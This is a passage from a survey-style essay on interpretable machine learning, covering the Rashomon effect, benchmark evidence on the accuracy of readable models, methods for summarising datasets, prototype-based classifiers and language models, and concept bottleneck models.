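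A benchmark that holds the features fixed can't measure one benefit that Rudin claims for interpretable models. As Laub and colleagues summarise her argument, engineers can see what is going wrong in a transparent model, correct the data or the features, and get better predictions.

The cost also depends on how readable the model has to be. Laub and colleagues, adapting a formula from Rudin and others, describe training as minimising

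average loss + *C* × interpretability penalty,

where a larger *C* gives more weight to readability. In their experiment, a penalty on jagged curves produced smooth ones that were easier to read but missed some real turning points. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of questions, which still allows 64 leaves. A bank that wanted no more than ten leaves might have to accept a larger cost.

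### The Rashomon argument

There is a theoretical reason to expect the cost to be small for many problems. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in a given class that satisfies

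*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*,

where *f*\* is the best model in the class and *ε* is a small tolerance. If the best model has an error of 20% and *ε* is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less. Researchers differ on which data to use for *L*. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) contrasts definitions based on training data with definitions based on data the models have not seen.

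Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that many problems have large Rashomon sets and that large sets tend to contain simple models. They measure a set's size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class that belong to the set. If both claims are right, an accurate simple model often exists, so engineers have reason to look for one.

A small calculation shows why the size of the Rashomon set might matter. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are in the Rashomon set and 500 are simple enough to read. If the simple models were a random selection from the class, the chance that none of them was accurate would be about 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If the Rashomon set contained only ten models, that chance would be about 95%.

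Readable models are not a random selection. Semenova and colleagues call the assumption of random selection artificial and prove a result that doesn't need it. They assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance *δ* of it, and that the losses of two models differ by at most *K* times the distance between them. The simple neighbour of *f*\* then has a loss of at most *L*(*f*\*) + *Kδ*, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever *Kδ* is no greater than *ε*. If the set is large enough to contain many separate regions of a suitable width, it contains at least that many simple models.

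This proof depends mainly on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. If they are close enough, even a small Rashomon set contains a simple model. Without that assumption, an enormous set could contain no readable model. Semenova and colleagues consider their conditions natural, but admit that most are hard to verify for the variety of methods and datasets used in practice.

They list known results about how well one kind of function can approximate another, one of which shows where the assumption becomes implausible. A decision tree gives the same output for every case in a leaf. A broad class of functions of *d* inputs can be approximated by *N* such constant pieces with an error of at most a constant times *N*^(−1/*d*). Halving this limit takes 2^*d* times as many pieces, which is four times as many with two inputs and about a million times with twenty. This is only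 an upper limit on the error, and real tables are often much easier to approximate because a few columns may matter far more than the rest. But a photograph has many thousands of pixels, none of which means much alone.

The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a short decision tree over raw pixels to be accurate. Concept bottleneck models try to supply named features instead, with mixed effects on accuracy. Text poses similar difficulties. Gao and colleagues say that linear and additive models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks, although they think newer designs can be both interpretable and competitive.

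Semenova and colleagues have some direct evidence for tabular data. They fitted decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree to 52 datasets from a public repository. In all 52, making the model class more complex at first lowered the error while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or grew. After a certain point, extra complexity hardly reduced the error, and the ratio fell. This turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. They also report that where Rashomon sets were large, different learning methods tended to perform similarly and accurate simple models existed.

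*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a quick test as a rule of thumb. Before searching for an interpretable model, an engineer can run several standard methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. Similar results suggest a large Rashomon set, and so a better chance of finding a simple model that performs as well. The test isn't conclusive, because all the methods might do equally badly if the data leaves out something important. A simple model that matched them would then still be a poor basis for decisions.

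Even when an accurate simple model exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best sparse tree, rule list or scoring system can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT took roughly a hundred times as long to train as a greedy tree program. Its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate, so patterns like the lamp and its three switches may be uncommon in real tables.

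### Evidence from tables

Rudin's 2018 paper includes a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as the commercial risk score COMPAS. That is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, because COMPAS may not be the best model available without that requirement. A 2023 comparison by Wang and others, cited by Laub and colleagues, found that interpretable models could predict reoffending as well as opaque ones.

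The other case is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and asked researchers to build an opaque model and explain it. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin later wrote that the team had found that neural networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. In both cases, people had already chosen meaningful columns, and the outcome depended partly on events that no column recorded, such as losing a job. Flexible models have less room to outperform simpler ones under those conditions.

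Papers that favor EBMs, such as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), make the broader claim that EBMs are comparable in accuracy to random forests and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Results from larger benchmarks are more mixed.

Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for choosing between two classes. They tuned each method for up to 50 rounds on each dataset. EBMs ranked first for predicting numbers, but their lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear models ranked near the bottom. For choosing between classes, EBMs had a small lead, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did badly, and the other methods were hard to tell apart.

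This is good evidence about which readable model to try first. It also shows that interpretable models vary too much to be judged as a group, since replacing an EBM with a linear model could greatly reduce accuracy. However, Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods with one another, so their rankings don't show how far the best of them falls short of an unrestricted model.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared an EBM with unrestricted models. They tested 16 models on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They also averaged the predictions of several tuned versions of each model, which is called ensembling. With ensembling, the four strongest models were the neural networks TabM and RealMLP and the boosted-tree programs LightGBM and CatBoost. The EBM was not among them,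 even though its own developers had supplied the range of settings to try.

The ensembling doesn't necessarily make the contest unfair to people who need a readable model. If engineers average the total scores of several EBMs before converting them into probabilities, the result is still an additive model, and its curve for each feature is the average of the separate curves. It may have more grids, because the EBMs may have selected different pairs of features. By contrast, an average of several decision trees is much harder to read than one tree.

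Unrestricted models have since improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, which can make predictions on a new dataset by taking its training rows as input, without further training. Erickson and colleagues already found them dominant on small datasets. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported a score of 1,904 for one such model on the TabArena leaderboard, placing it fourth among 109 entries and 94 points behind LimiX-2-1016. On a version of the leaderboard with 99 methods, *TabAbax* (2026) gives another model, Kumo-Tabular, a score of 1,957 and a win rate of 94.6% against the other methods. An EBM that matched XGBoost would therefore no longer match the best unrestricted model.

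These scores are Elo ratings. A model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it about ten times out of eleven. The ratings measure how often a model wins, but the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model depends on the margin. A network that was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than an EBM on every dataset would win every comparison and have a far higher rating, yet few banks would give up readability for so small a gain. The leaderboard is strong evidence that choosing a readable model usually loses some accuracy, but weak evidence of how much.

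The benchmark also has limits that could make readable models look better or worse than they are. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets with fewer than 500 training cases and datasets in which conditions change over time, and they didn't construct new features, which they say could change the ranking. Billa and colleagues tested interpretable methods on altered data, for example by leaving a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the best at predicting numbers, while decision trees fell in the ranking.

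Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict holds for some tabular problems, but it should not be treated as a general rule, even for tabular data. An institution can give an EBM and a strong unrestricted model the same data and tuning, measure the difference in accuracy on its own problem, and then decide whether interpretability is worth any accuracy it would lose.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

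A large Rashomon set also lets people choose between models. Two models with the same accuracy may rely on different features, and a hospital or court may have good reasons to prefer one. Researchers had already found ways to explore the Rashomon sets of sparse trees and additive models. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to concept bottleneck models for images in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*.

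Such a set is effectively infinite, and many of its members differ only trivially, so Feng and colleagues looked for ten models that were accurate and different from one another. The ten share one large image network with fixed parameters, and each has its own small trainable addition. Training lowers the error of the worst model in the group and penalises the models for producing similar concept scores. A model belongs in the Rashomon set if its share of wrong labels plus its share of wrong concepts is within *ε* = 0.03 of a reference model's total on validation data. If the extra error is split evenly between labels and concepts, that allows about 1.5 percentage points for each.

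They tested the method on five collections of images. To measure variety, they listed the ten most influential concepts in each model and counted the different concepts across the lists. On a collection of animal photographs, the lists for their ten models contained 59 different concepts, compared with 43 for models trained separately from random starting points. On the CUB bird photographs, the figures were 63 and 51. Training the ten models together took 2.8 gigabytes of memory on the animal photographs, compared with 37.

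The models reached the same answers in recognisably different ways. To identify a beaver, one relied mostly on what the animal lacked, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another gave weight to its chewing teeth and small size. Some gave weight to concepts that look irrelevant, such as "jungle". A user who distrusts that concept can switch to an equally accurate model that depends on it less, without training a new one.

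Users can also choose a model for its fairness. On photographs of faces, the ten models had similar accuracy, but their equal-opportunity gaps ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. This gap is the difference between two groups in how often a model recognises people who have the trait it predicts. Feng and colleagues describe the fairer model as free because choosing it does not reduce accuracy. Part of the gain in fairness may be luck, since the smallest of ten measured gaps is likely to be somewhat larger on new photographs.

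Disagreement among the models can be useful too. In a test on images of skin lesions, Feng and colleagues' system withheld its prediction when the models disagreed too much and asked an expert about a particular concept. It then gave more weight to the models that agreed with the expert. Compared with a similar safeguard based on a single model, the system answered more cases, asked fewer questions and was more accurate on the cases it answered. The models' variety also helped with two similar birds. Average accuracy was 92% for the indigo bunting and 81% for the blue grosbeak, compared with 89% and 73% for separately trained models.

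A wider choice of equally accurate models also makes dishonesty easier, because a company could pick the one whose reasons look best to a regulator and present it as the only one. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance, checking models for irrelevant concepts and reporting the whole group alongside the chosen model. Their reference model is itself a concept bottleneck model, so "equally accurate" means as accurate as another interpretable model. An unrestricted image classifier might still be more accurate than all ten.

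## Summarising a dataset by examples and descriptions

Knowing which patterns the training data contain helps people train models and choose among equally accurate ones. A dataset summary is a short account, drawn from the examples, that lets a person learn what a dataset contains without looking through all of it. It may consist of a few selected examples, a few sentences, or a list of named features with their frequencies.

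In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset record information that examples may not show, including why they collected the data, how they labelled it and which uses they advise against. For instance, someone could look at every photograph in CUB without discovering how its makers assigned the visual attributes. But a datasheet might omit details that the makers never measured, such as how many of the sparrows face away from the camera.

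A coreset is a subset that engineers train on in place of the full dataset, hoping to get nearly as good a model with less computation. The best subset for training may contain thousands of borderline cases and few typical ones, so it may not show a reader what the full dataset is like. Dataset distillation replaces the real examples with a few synthetic ones that train a model efficiently. It is different from model distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The synthetic images can look like coloured noise because the procedure optimises them only for training.

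### Typical examples and the ones they miss

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed MMD-critic, a method that selects both prototypes and criticisms. They worried that people who see only typical examples will assume that everything in the dataset looks like them.

The method needs a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two examples are. A common choice gives 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how badly a set *S* of *m* prototypes represents a dataset *X* of *n* examples:

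MMD²(*X*, *S*) = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ).

The first term depends only on the data. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble many examples, and the last term raises it when the prototypes resemble one another, so a good set of prototypes is both typical and varied.

Suppose a dataset has four identical points A and two identical points B, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between the groups. The first term is (16 + 4)/36, or 5/9. If the prototypes are {A, A}, each matches four data points, so the middle term is (2/12) × 8 = 4/3. The last term is 1, and the squared discrepancy is 5/9 − 4/3 + 1 = 2/9. If the prototypes are {A, B}, the squared discrepancy is 5/9 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/18, a quarter as large.

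Trying every possible set of prototypes would take too long on a real dataset, so MMD-critic chooses them greedily. It starts with the single best prototype and keeps adding whichever example lowers the discrepancy most. In the toy dataset it picks A first, because A alone gives a discrepancy of 2/9 and B alone gives 8/9. Adding a second A would leave the discrepancy at 2/9, so it picks B next. Adding another A then brings the discrepancy to 0, since the prototypes now have the same two-to-one ratio of A to B as the data.

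Kim and colleagues prove that if the kernel meets certain conditions, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value of their objective, which is the first term of the formula minus the squared discrepancy. Jitkrittum (2017) lists these conditions in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides on the paper, and they are very strict. One limits the similarity between two different examples to 1/(*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3) of an example's similarity to itself, which is about a billionth for a thousand photographs. A summary requires a kernel that puts similar photographs together, and such a kernel will not satisfy this condition. The greedy choice may still work well, as it does in the toy dataset, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

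To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses a witness function, which compares how similar a point is to the data and to the prototypes:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *s*ⱼ).

The function *f* is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* used it earlier to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its training data. MMD-critic picks the points at which *f* is furthest from zero, with an extra term that favours variety among them.

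| Prototypes | Squared discrepancy | *f* at A | *f* at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} or {A, A} | 2/9 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| {B} | 8/9 | +2/3 | −2/3 |
| {A, B} | 1/18 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| {A, A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The toy dataset shows a weakness in this rule. With the prototypes {A, A}, B is the obvious criticism because no prototype resembles it, but the rule rates A and B equally because it ignores the sign of *f*. A user who wants only the neglected examples should also check the sign.

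The summary also depends heavily on the kernel. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, Kim and colleagues compared embeddings from a neural network instead of raw pixels. The criticisms for two dog breeds included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes, all of which a person would recognise as unusual. However, an opaque network determined which photographs counted as similar. If its embeddings barely capture a bird's posture, sparrows seen from behind won't stand out as criticisms, even if every prototype faces forwards.

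Kim and colleagues tested the method on people in a pilot study. For each question, participants saw six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose the group a new photograph belonged to. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with a large set of raw images. They answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 when they also saw criticisms.

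Only four people took part according to the text Jitkrittum reproduces, or three according to Kim and colleagues' talk. The standard deviation was 20 percentage points with criticisms and 41 without. The results weakly support choosing examples carefully instead of at random, and barely support the claim that criticisms help. Participants sorted animals, so the study didn't test whether a summary helps people predict what a classifier will do.

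*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends the method by giving each prototype a non-negative weight. In the toy dataset, it picks A with weight 2/3 and then B with weight 1/3, and the discrepancy falls to 0 with two prototypes instead of three. A reader can also see from the weights that A is twice as common as B. Its theory covers any symmetric positive definite kernel, a much wider class than the earlier guarantee allows. To save time, the program picks the candidate with the steepest gradient at each step instead of recomputing the best weights for every candidate.

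ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues had records of about 80 million customers of a large retailer, including some 2 million in its loyalty scheme. They used ProtoDash to find the regular customers who best represented the loyalty group. The retailer's experts said that 83 of the 100 customers with the highest weights joined the scheme the following year. By comparison, the researchers knew of only 9,878 regular customers who had joined in the year before.

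The same experiment shows how a summary differs from a coreset. ProtoDash selected about 1.5 million regular customers, and a model trained on them and the loyalty group predicted spending better than a model trained on everyone. The selection used for training was a coreset, since 1.5 million records are too many for anyone to read, while the 100 records that the experts examined were a summary.

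Gurumoorthy and colleagues are less convincing when they interpret such matches causally. They applied ProtoDash to 40 American health questionnaires and found that the prototypes that best represented the income questionnaire came from the one on early childhood. They take this to show that early childhood most affects income. ProtoDash measures only how similar two sets of answers are, so any effect of childhood on income would need separate evidence.

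### Describing differences in words

Readers shown selected examples still have to work out what the examples have in common. This is slow when the texts are long, and two readers may notice different things. Language models can propose a description of what the examples share, but someone then has to check whether it is true of the data.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a system with a proposer and a verifier. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, takes five texts from each of two groups and completes a sentence about how the second group differs, for example "is more positive". A separate classifier helps by picking out texts that clearly belong to one group or the other. The system repeats this with different texts until it has 60 candidate descriptions.

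Five texts can easily share a feature by chance, so the verifier, a question-answering model, checks each description against 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group. For each pair, it judges whether the description fits the second group's text better. The system keeps the five descriptions that best distinguish the two groups.

On 54 classification datasets with human-written descriptions, the best version of the system produced a description with the same or nearly the same meaning as the human one in 76% of cases. A smaller GPT-3 model without special training or a verifier did so in 7%. Some of the descriptions that didn't match revealed things that users of the data had missed. For example, several research papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can recognise subjective writing, but the system correctly described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot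 summaries.

In a later system, called D5, the user also states a goal. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, give the example of comparing what patients report after taking two drugs. A useful description might be that patients on drug A more often mention feelings of paranoia. D5 measures the validity of a description *h* as

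*V*(*h*) = (share of texts in A for which *h* is true) − (share of texts in B for which *h* is true).

If 12% of reports on drug A mention paranoia and 4% of those on drug B do, the validity is 0.08. A description can have perfect validity and still be useless. For example, if the goal is to compare the writing style of essays with high and low marks, "achieves higher scores" is true of every high-scoring essay and no low-scoring one, but it doesn't describe style. Zhong and colleagues therefore rate relevance separately. On their collection of 675 real comparisons, the proposer produced relevant candidates 31% more often when it was given the goal.

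The automatic check in D5 is not fully independent of the proposer, because both use the same half of the data. Zhong and colleagues split each collection of texts in half. The proposer reads samples from the exploration half, and an automatic validator tests the proposals on that same half, discarding any whose difference is not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.001. Only human evaluators use the other half. The automatic step is still useful because it covers many more texts than the proposer reads in one prompt. But the significance test assumes that the hypothesis was chosen without looking at the data, whereas the proposer bases its hypotheses on samples of that data. Users should repeat the test on texts the proposer has not read, especially when the collection is small.

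Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, argue that no single form of summary suits every kind of data. For texts, their toolbox uses a language model to create attributes that people can understand, then compares the datasets on them. For images and medical signals, it uses prototypes, because a single pixel or heart monitor reading means little to a person. The prototypes can support statements such as "dataset B contains fewer examples that look like this".

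Tables already have meaningful columns, so for them the toolbox compares each column's importance in the two datasets and searches for the rows whose removal would bring the importances closest together. A column's importance can vary greatly between equally good models, so Babbar and colleagues average it over the Rashomon set of nearly optimal decision trees and over repeated random samples of the data. The average is a more reliable guide to what the data support than one tree, but it doesn't describe any particular tree that a bank or hospital might use.

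### Counting features across a collection

A proposer that reads a few texts at a time may never encounter a pattern that occurs in one text out of a thousand. Researchers have recently used sparse autoencoders to search whole collections instead. A language model reads every text, the autoencoder records which features are active, and a program counts them. The summary lists the features whose counts differ most between two collections, with a description of each.

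In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with asking language models to find the differences directly. They report that the autoencoder features revealed larger differences at one-half to one-eighth of the cost. When they compared responses from ten AI models, they found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than the other nine.

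Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to study preference data. In this data, people choose the better of two responses, and developers train language models on their choices. The method finds features that distinguish the two responses, has a language model describe each feature, and estimates how well each feature predicts the choice. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the predictive success of opaque models. Preferences varied with the source of the data: Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the annotators of some other datasets disfavoured them.

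Users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against responses that refused a request, often in favour of toxic ones. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and trained on the corrected data. They report a 37% improvement in safety with no loss of general performance. This result validates the summary more strongly than a plausible list of features would, because it shows that the summary identified examples that affected training.

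Korznikov and colleagues' doubts about whether a language model uses such features matter less here, because a dataset summary only needs descriptions that are true of the texts. A person can check this by reading some of them. But if autoencoders miss rare features in real texts, as most types did on artificial data, the summary will omit the unusual cases that criticisms are supposed to reveal.

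Another option is to describe a dataset using a fixed list of named concepts. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with concepts from their own library, Atlas, before training a model on that text.

### Predicting by comparison with examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier with prototypes built into it. ProtoPNet classifies a new photograph by comparing it with these prototypes. One prototype might represent the throat of a particular bird species, as seen in one training photograph.

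ProtoPNet uses a neural network to convert the new photograph into a grid of embeddings, one for each region. It compares each prototype with every region, records the score of the best match, and computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest region of a training photograph of its species. The user can then see the matching region and the prototype's source, with the message "this looks like that".

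Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs of CUB's 200 bird species, cropped to show the bird. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. Adding together the scores of several ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, comparable to strong opaque models of the time. But the combined model is harder to read because each network has its own prototypes, ten per species in the original design.

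ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to compute its predictions, so the part people can read is part of the computation. But a score measures similarity between embeddings, and a person comparing the two image regions may judge their similarity differently. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem in two ways in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a prototype showing a bird's head then matched the bird's belly. They also trained ProtoPNet on data in which some species' photographs were heavily JPEG-compressed. The similarity scores then depended partly on compression, which a viewer comparing the birds would hardly notice.

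The compression experiment is more worrying for ordinary use because the problem it shows can arise without an attacker. Photographs of different species might easily come from different cameras or websites, and so be compressed differently. The explanation "this throat looks like that throat" would then be accurate in that the model computed high scores, but a user would misunderstand why they were high. The model therefore meets the nativeness condition but fails the interpretation condition.

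*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to text with PRISM, a design for models that predict the next token. Two of the paper's four authors, including Julius Adebayo, work at Guide Labs. A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so giving every prototype its own score for every token would require an enormous table. PRISM instead places its prototypes in the same space as the model's final activations, so the existing output layer can convert them into token scores.

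At each position in a text, PRISM compares the final activation vector *z* with all the prototypes and keeps the few that are most similar, typically 16 in the small experiments. If *p*ᵢ is a prototype, *a*ᵢ its similarity to *z* and *W* the output layer, then

logits = *Wz* = Σ *a*ᵢ(*Wp*ᵢ) + *Wr*, where *r* = *z* − Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

The residual *r* is whatever the active prototypes leave out. Ley and colleagues illustrate the sum with a children's story about mending something, in which the missing word follows "with a little". One prototype, associated with common phrases, mostly supports "bit". Another supports practical words such as "help", and a third supports "love", "care" and "effort". For each prototype, the user can look up similar passages in the training data.

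This equation would hold for any prototypes, even random ones, because the residual makes up the difference. If someone changed a prototype and recalculated the residual, the logits would stay the same. Editing a prototype changes the output only if the residual is held fixed, as in Ley and colleagues' interventions. So the prototypes don't necessarily explain much just because the contributions add up exactly. How much they explain depends on how much of the prediction they account for and whether they resemble real text.

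During training, one penalty keeps the residual small, another pulls each prototype towards its nearest token in the current batch of text, and a third pulls each token towards its nearest prototype. Ley and colleagues tested the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for children. Removing the residual raised the prediction loss by 0.64, which roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives the correct token. Removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08, which divides that probability by about 3,000. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, although the residual is not negligible.

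Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM has no projection step, and its prototypes are the centres of clusters instead of particular examples. The reason Ley and colleagues give is that each position in a training text has only one actual next token, while a prototype has to represent a range of possible continuations. The user therefore sees passages near the prototype, not the prototype itself, and relies on a short name that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote from those passages and the tokens that the prototype makes more likely.

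Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to a model they had already trained in the usual way. After further training, the model predicted as well as PRISM, but the prototypes fitted it less well. Their average similarity to the nearest real token reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when the whole model had trained with prototypes from the start, and they carried 60–72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94%. This is direct evidence that some kinds of interpretability are easier to build in than to add later.

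PRISM appears to sacrifice little accuracy so far. Across models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, it either beat matching ordinary models on standard benchmarks or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. The largest of these models is far smaller than leading commercial ones. In the TinyStories experiments, pulling the prototypes towards real text had little effect on predictions, raising the loss from 1.2435 to 1.2513. The prototypes' average similarity to their nearest token rose from 0.18 to 0.99.

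### What the data can reveal about a model

Suppose every Savannah sparrow in a collection of sparrow photographs has a striped chest and stands on short grass, while every Le Conte's sparrow has a plain chest and perches among reeds. A good summary would mention both the chests and the backgrounds. One classifier trained on this collection might rely on stripes and another on grass. Both could classify every photograph in it correctly, but they would disagree about a striped bird among reeds.

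Two classifiers trained on the same dataset have the same dataset summary, so the summary can show what a model could have learned from the data, but not what a particular model learned.

Real models differ in this way, as Feng and colleagues' ten concept bottleneck models did when identifying a beaver, and as two versions of a model did in the TinyStories experiments. When the next word was "cake", the leading prototype favoured words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" in the version trained without the pull towards real text, but "cake", "pastry" and "batter" in the version trained with it. Both versions trained on the same stories and had almost the same loss. Ley and colleagues note that even when the training objective stays the same, randomness in training means that each run produces one of many possible models.

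It is also risky to infer that a model can't recognise something because the dataset lacks it. If a collection contains no sparrows seen from behind, a network trained on it from scratch has had no direct chance to learn that view. But engineers often start with a network already trained on millions of other images, and that network may recognise sparrows from behind. A summary of the sparrow photographs leaves out those earlier images, which also shaped the final classifier.

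A summary is still a good source of hypotheses. When Zhong and colleagues applied their 2022 system to a collection of text messages, they found that hyperlinks distinguished spam from ordinary messages. They also report that models trained on the collection always classify messages with hyperlinks as spam. The first finding comes from comparing the two groups of messages, but testing the second requires running the models, for instance on a harmless message that contains a link.

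Changing the data and retraining can show that certain examples matter, as it did for the LMArena votes, but not how the original model reaches a given answer. Looking up similar training passages, which PRISM and Guide Labs' Steerling-8B allow, provides weaker evidence, because a passage can resemble an output without influencing it. To establish influence, researchers would have to retrain without the passage and compare results over many runs, because even two runs on identical data can differ. Ley and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for language models.

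## How a concept bottleneck model works

A dataset summary can't show which of the available patterns a particular model has learned. A concept bottleneck model partly shows this by design, because whatever it uses from an input has to pass through a list of named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this approach with modern neural networks. It cites systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals in the same way, before ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy.

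### From photograph to concepts to species

In the sparrow model's formula, *f*(*g*(*x*)), the concept encoder *g* maps a photograph to concepts, and the label predictor *f* maps those concepts to a species. Each concept value is usually a "soft" number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the concept is present. Some models round these numbers to "hard" values of 0 or 1.

Suppose a label predictor for the two sparrow species uses only two marks, with these invented weights:

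score for Savannah = −0.5 + 2.0 × (striped chest) − 1.5 × (warm-coloured chest).

The formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. If the encoder detects neither mark, the score is −0.5 and the probability of Savannah is 0.38, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". A user who sees a stripe that the encoder missed can set "striped chest" to 1, which raises the score to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82 and changes the prediction to "Savannah". The user doesn't have to retrain the model or know the species. If the chest were warm-coloured as well, the score would be 0 and each species would have a probability of 0.5.

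An intervention like this changes a number inside the model, not the bird itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can therefore improve its estimate of the arthritis, even if treating the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

"Typed decision models" use the same design outside image recognition, as *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out. A developer writes a set of questions, which serve as the concepts. A language model picks an answer to each, and the combination of answers determines what the software does next.

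### Three ways to train it

Training requires examples that have both concept labels and a final label. If *L*_Y measures the error in the label and *L*_C the error in a concept, joint training adjusts both parts of the model at once to minimise, over all examples,

*L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* Σ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ).

*λ* sets how much the concept error counts towards the total error. For example, the encoder might give a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest 0.2 for the stripe and, correctly, 0 for a warm colour. The score is then −0.1 and the probability of Savannah is 0.475. Error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which makes the label error 0.74 and the concept error 1.61. The missed stripe accounts for most of the total when *λ* = 1, but adds less than 0.02 when *λ* = 0.01. Training with the smaller value therefore does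 little to correct the stripe detector unless the correction also helps predict the species.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The encoder learns concepts from photographs, and the label predictor learns species from the true concept labels. Bogani and colleagues trained their sparrow model this way, using 28,470 concept labels for the encoder and only 51 birds for the label predictor, which has just six inputs. In sequential training, the encoder learns the same way, but the label predictor learns from the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes.

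The choice between sequential and independent training affects what happens when someone corrects the concepts. In a dataset of 100 Savannah sparrows, all with a stripe on the chest, and 100 Le Conte's sparrows, all without one, an encoder might detect 80 of the 100 stripes and make no false detections. It would then report "no stripe" for 20 Savannahs and all 100 Le Conte's. A sequentially trained label predictor learns that a bird with no detected stripe has a 17% chance of being a Savannah, which is correct if nobody checks the encoder's output. An independently trained predictor learns that the chance is zero, which is correct only after an expert has confirmed that the stripe is absent. Independent training is therefore better if people will correct the model's concepts, and sequential training is better if they won't.

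Unlike sequential training, joint training also lets the encoder adjust its concept values to help the label predictor. This tends to improve label predictions, but the values may no longer match the concepts they are named after. As *λ* approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as *λ* grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

### Koh and colleagues' results

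Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on two tasks. In the first, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays by first predicting ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second used the 11,788 photographs in CUB, with 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The X-ray error below is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

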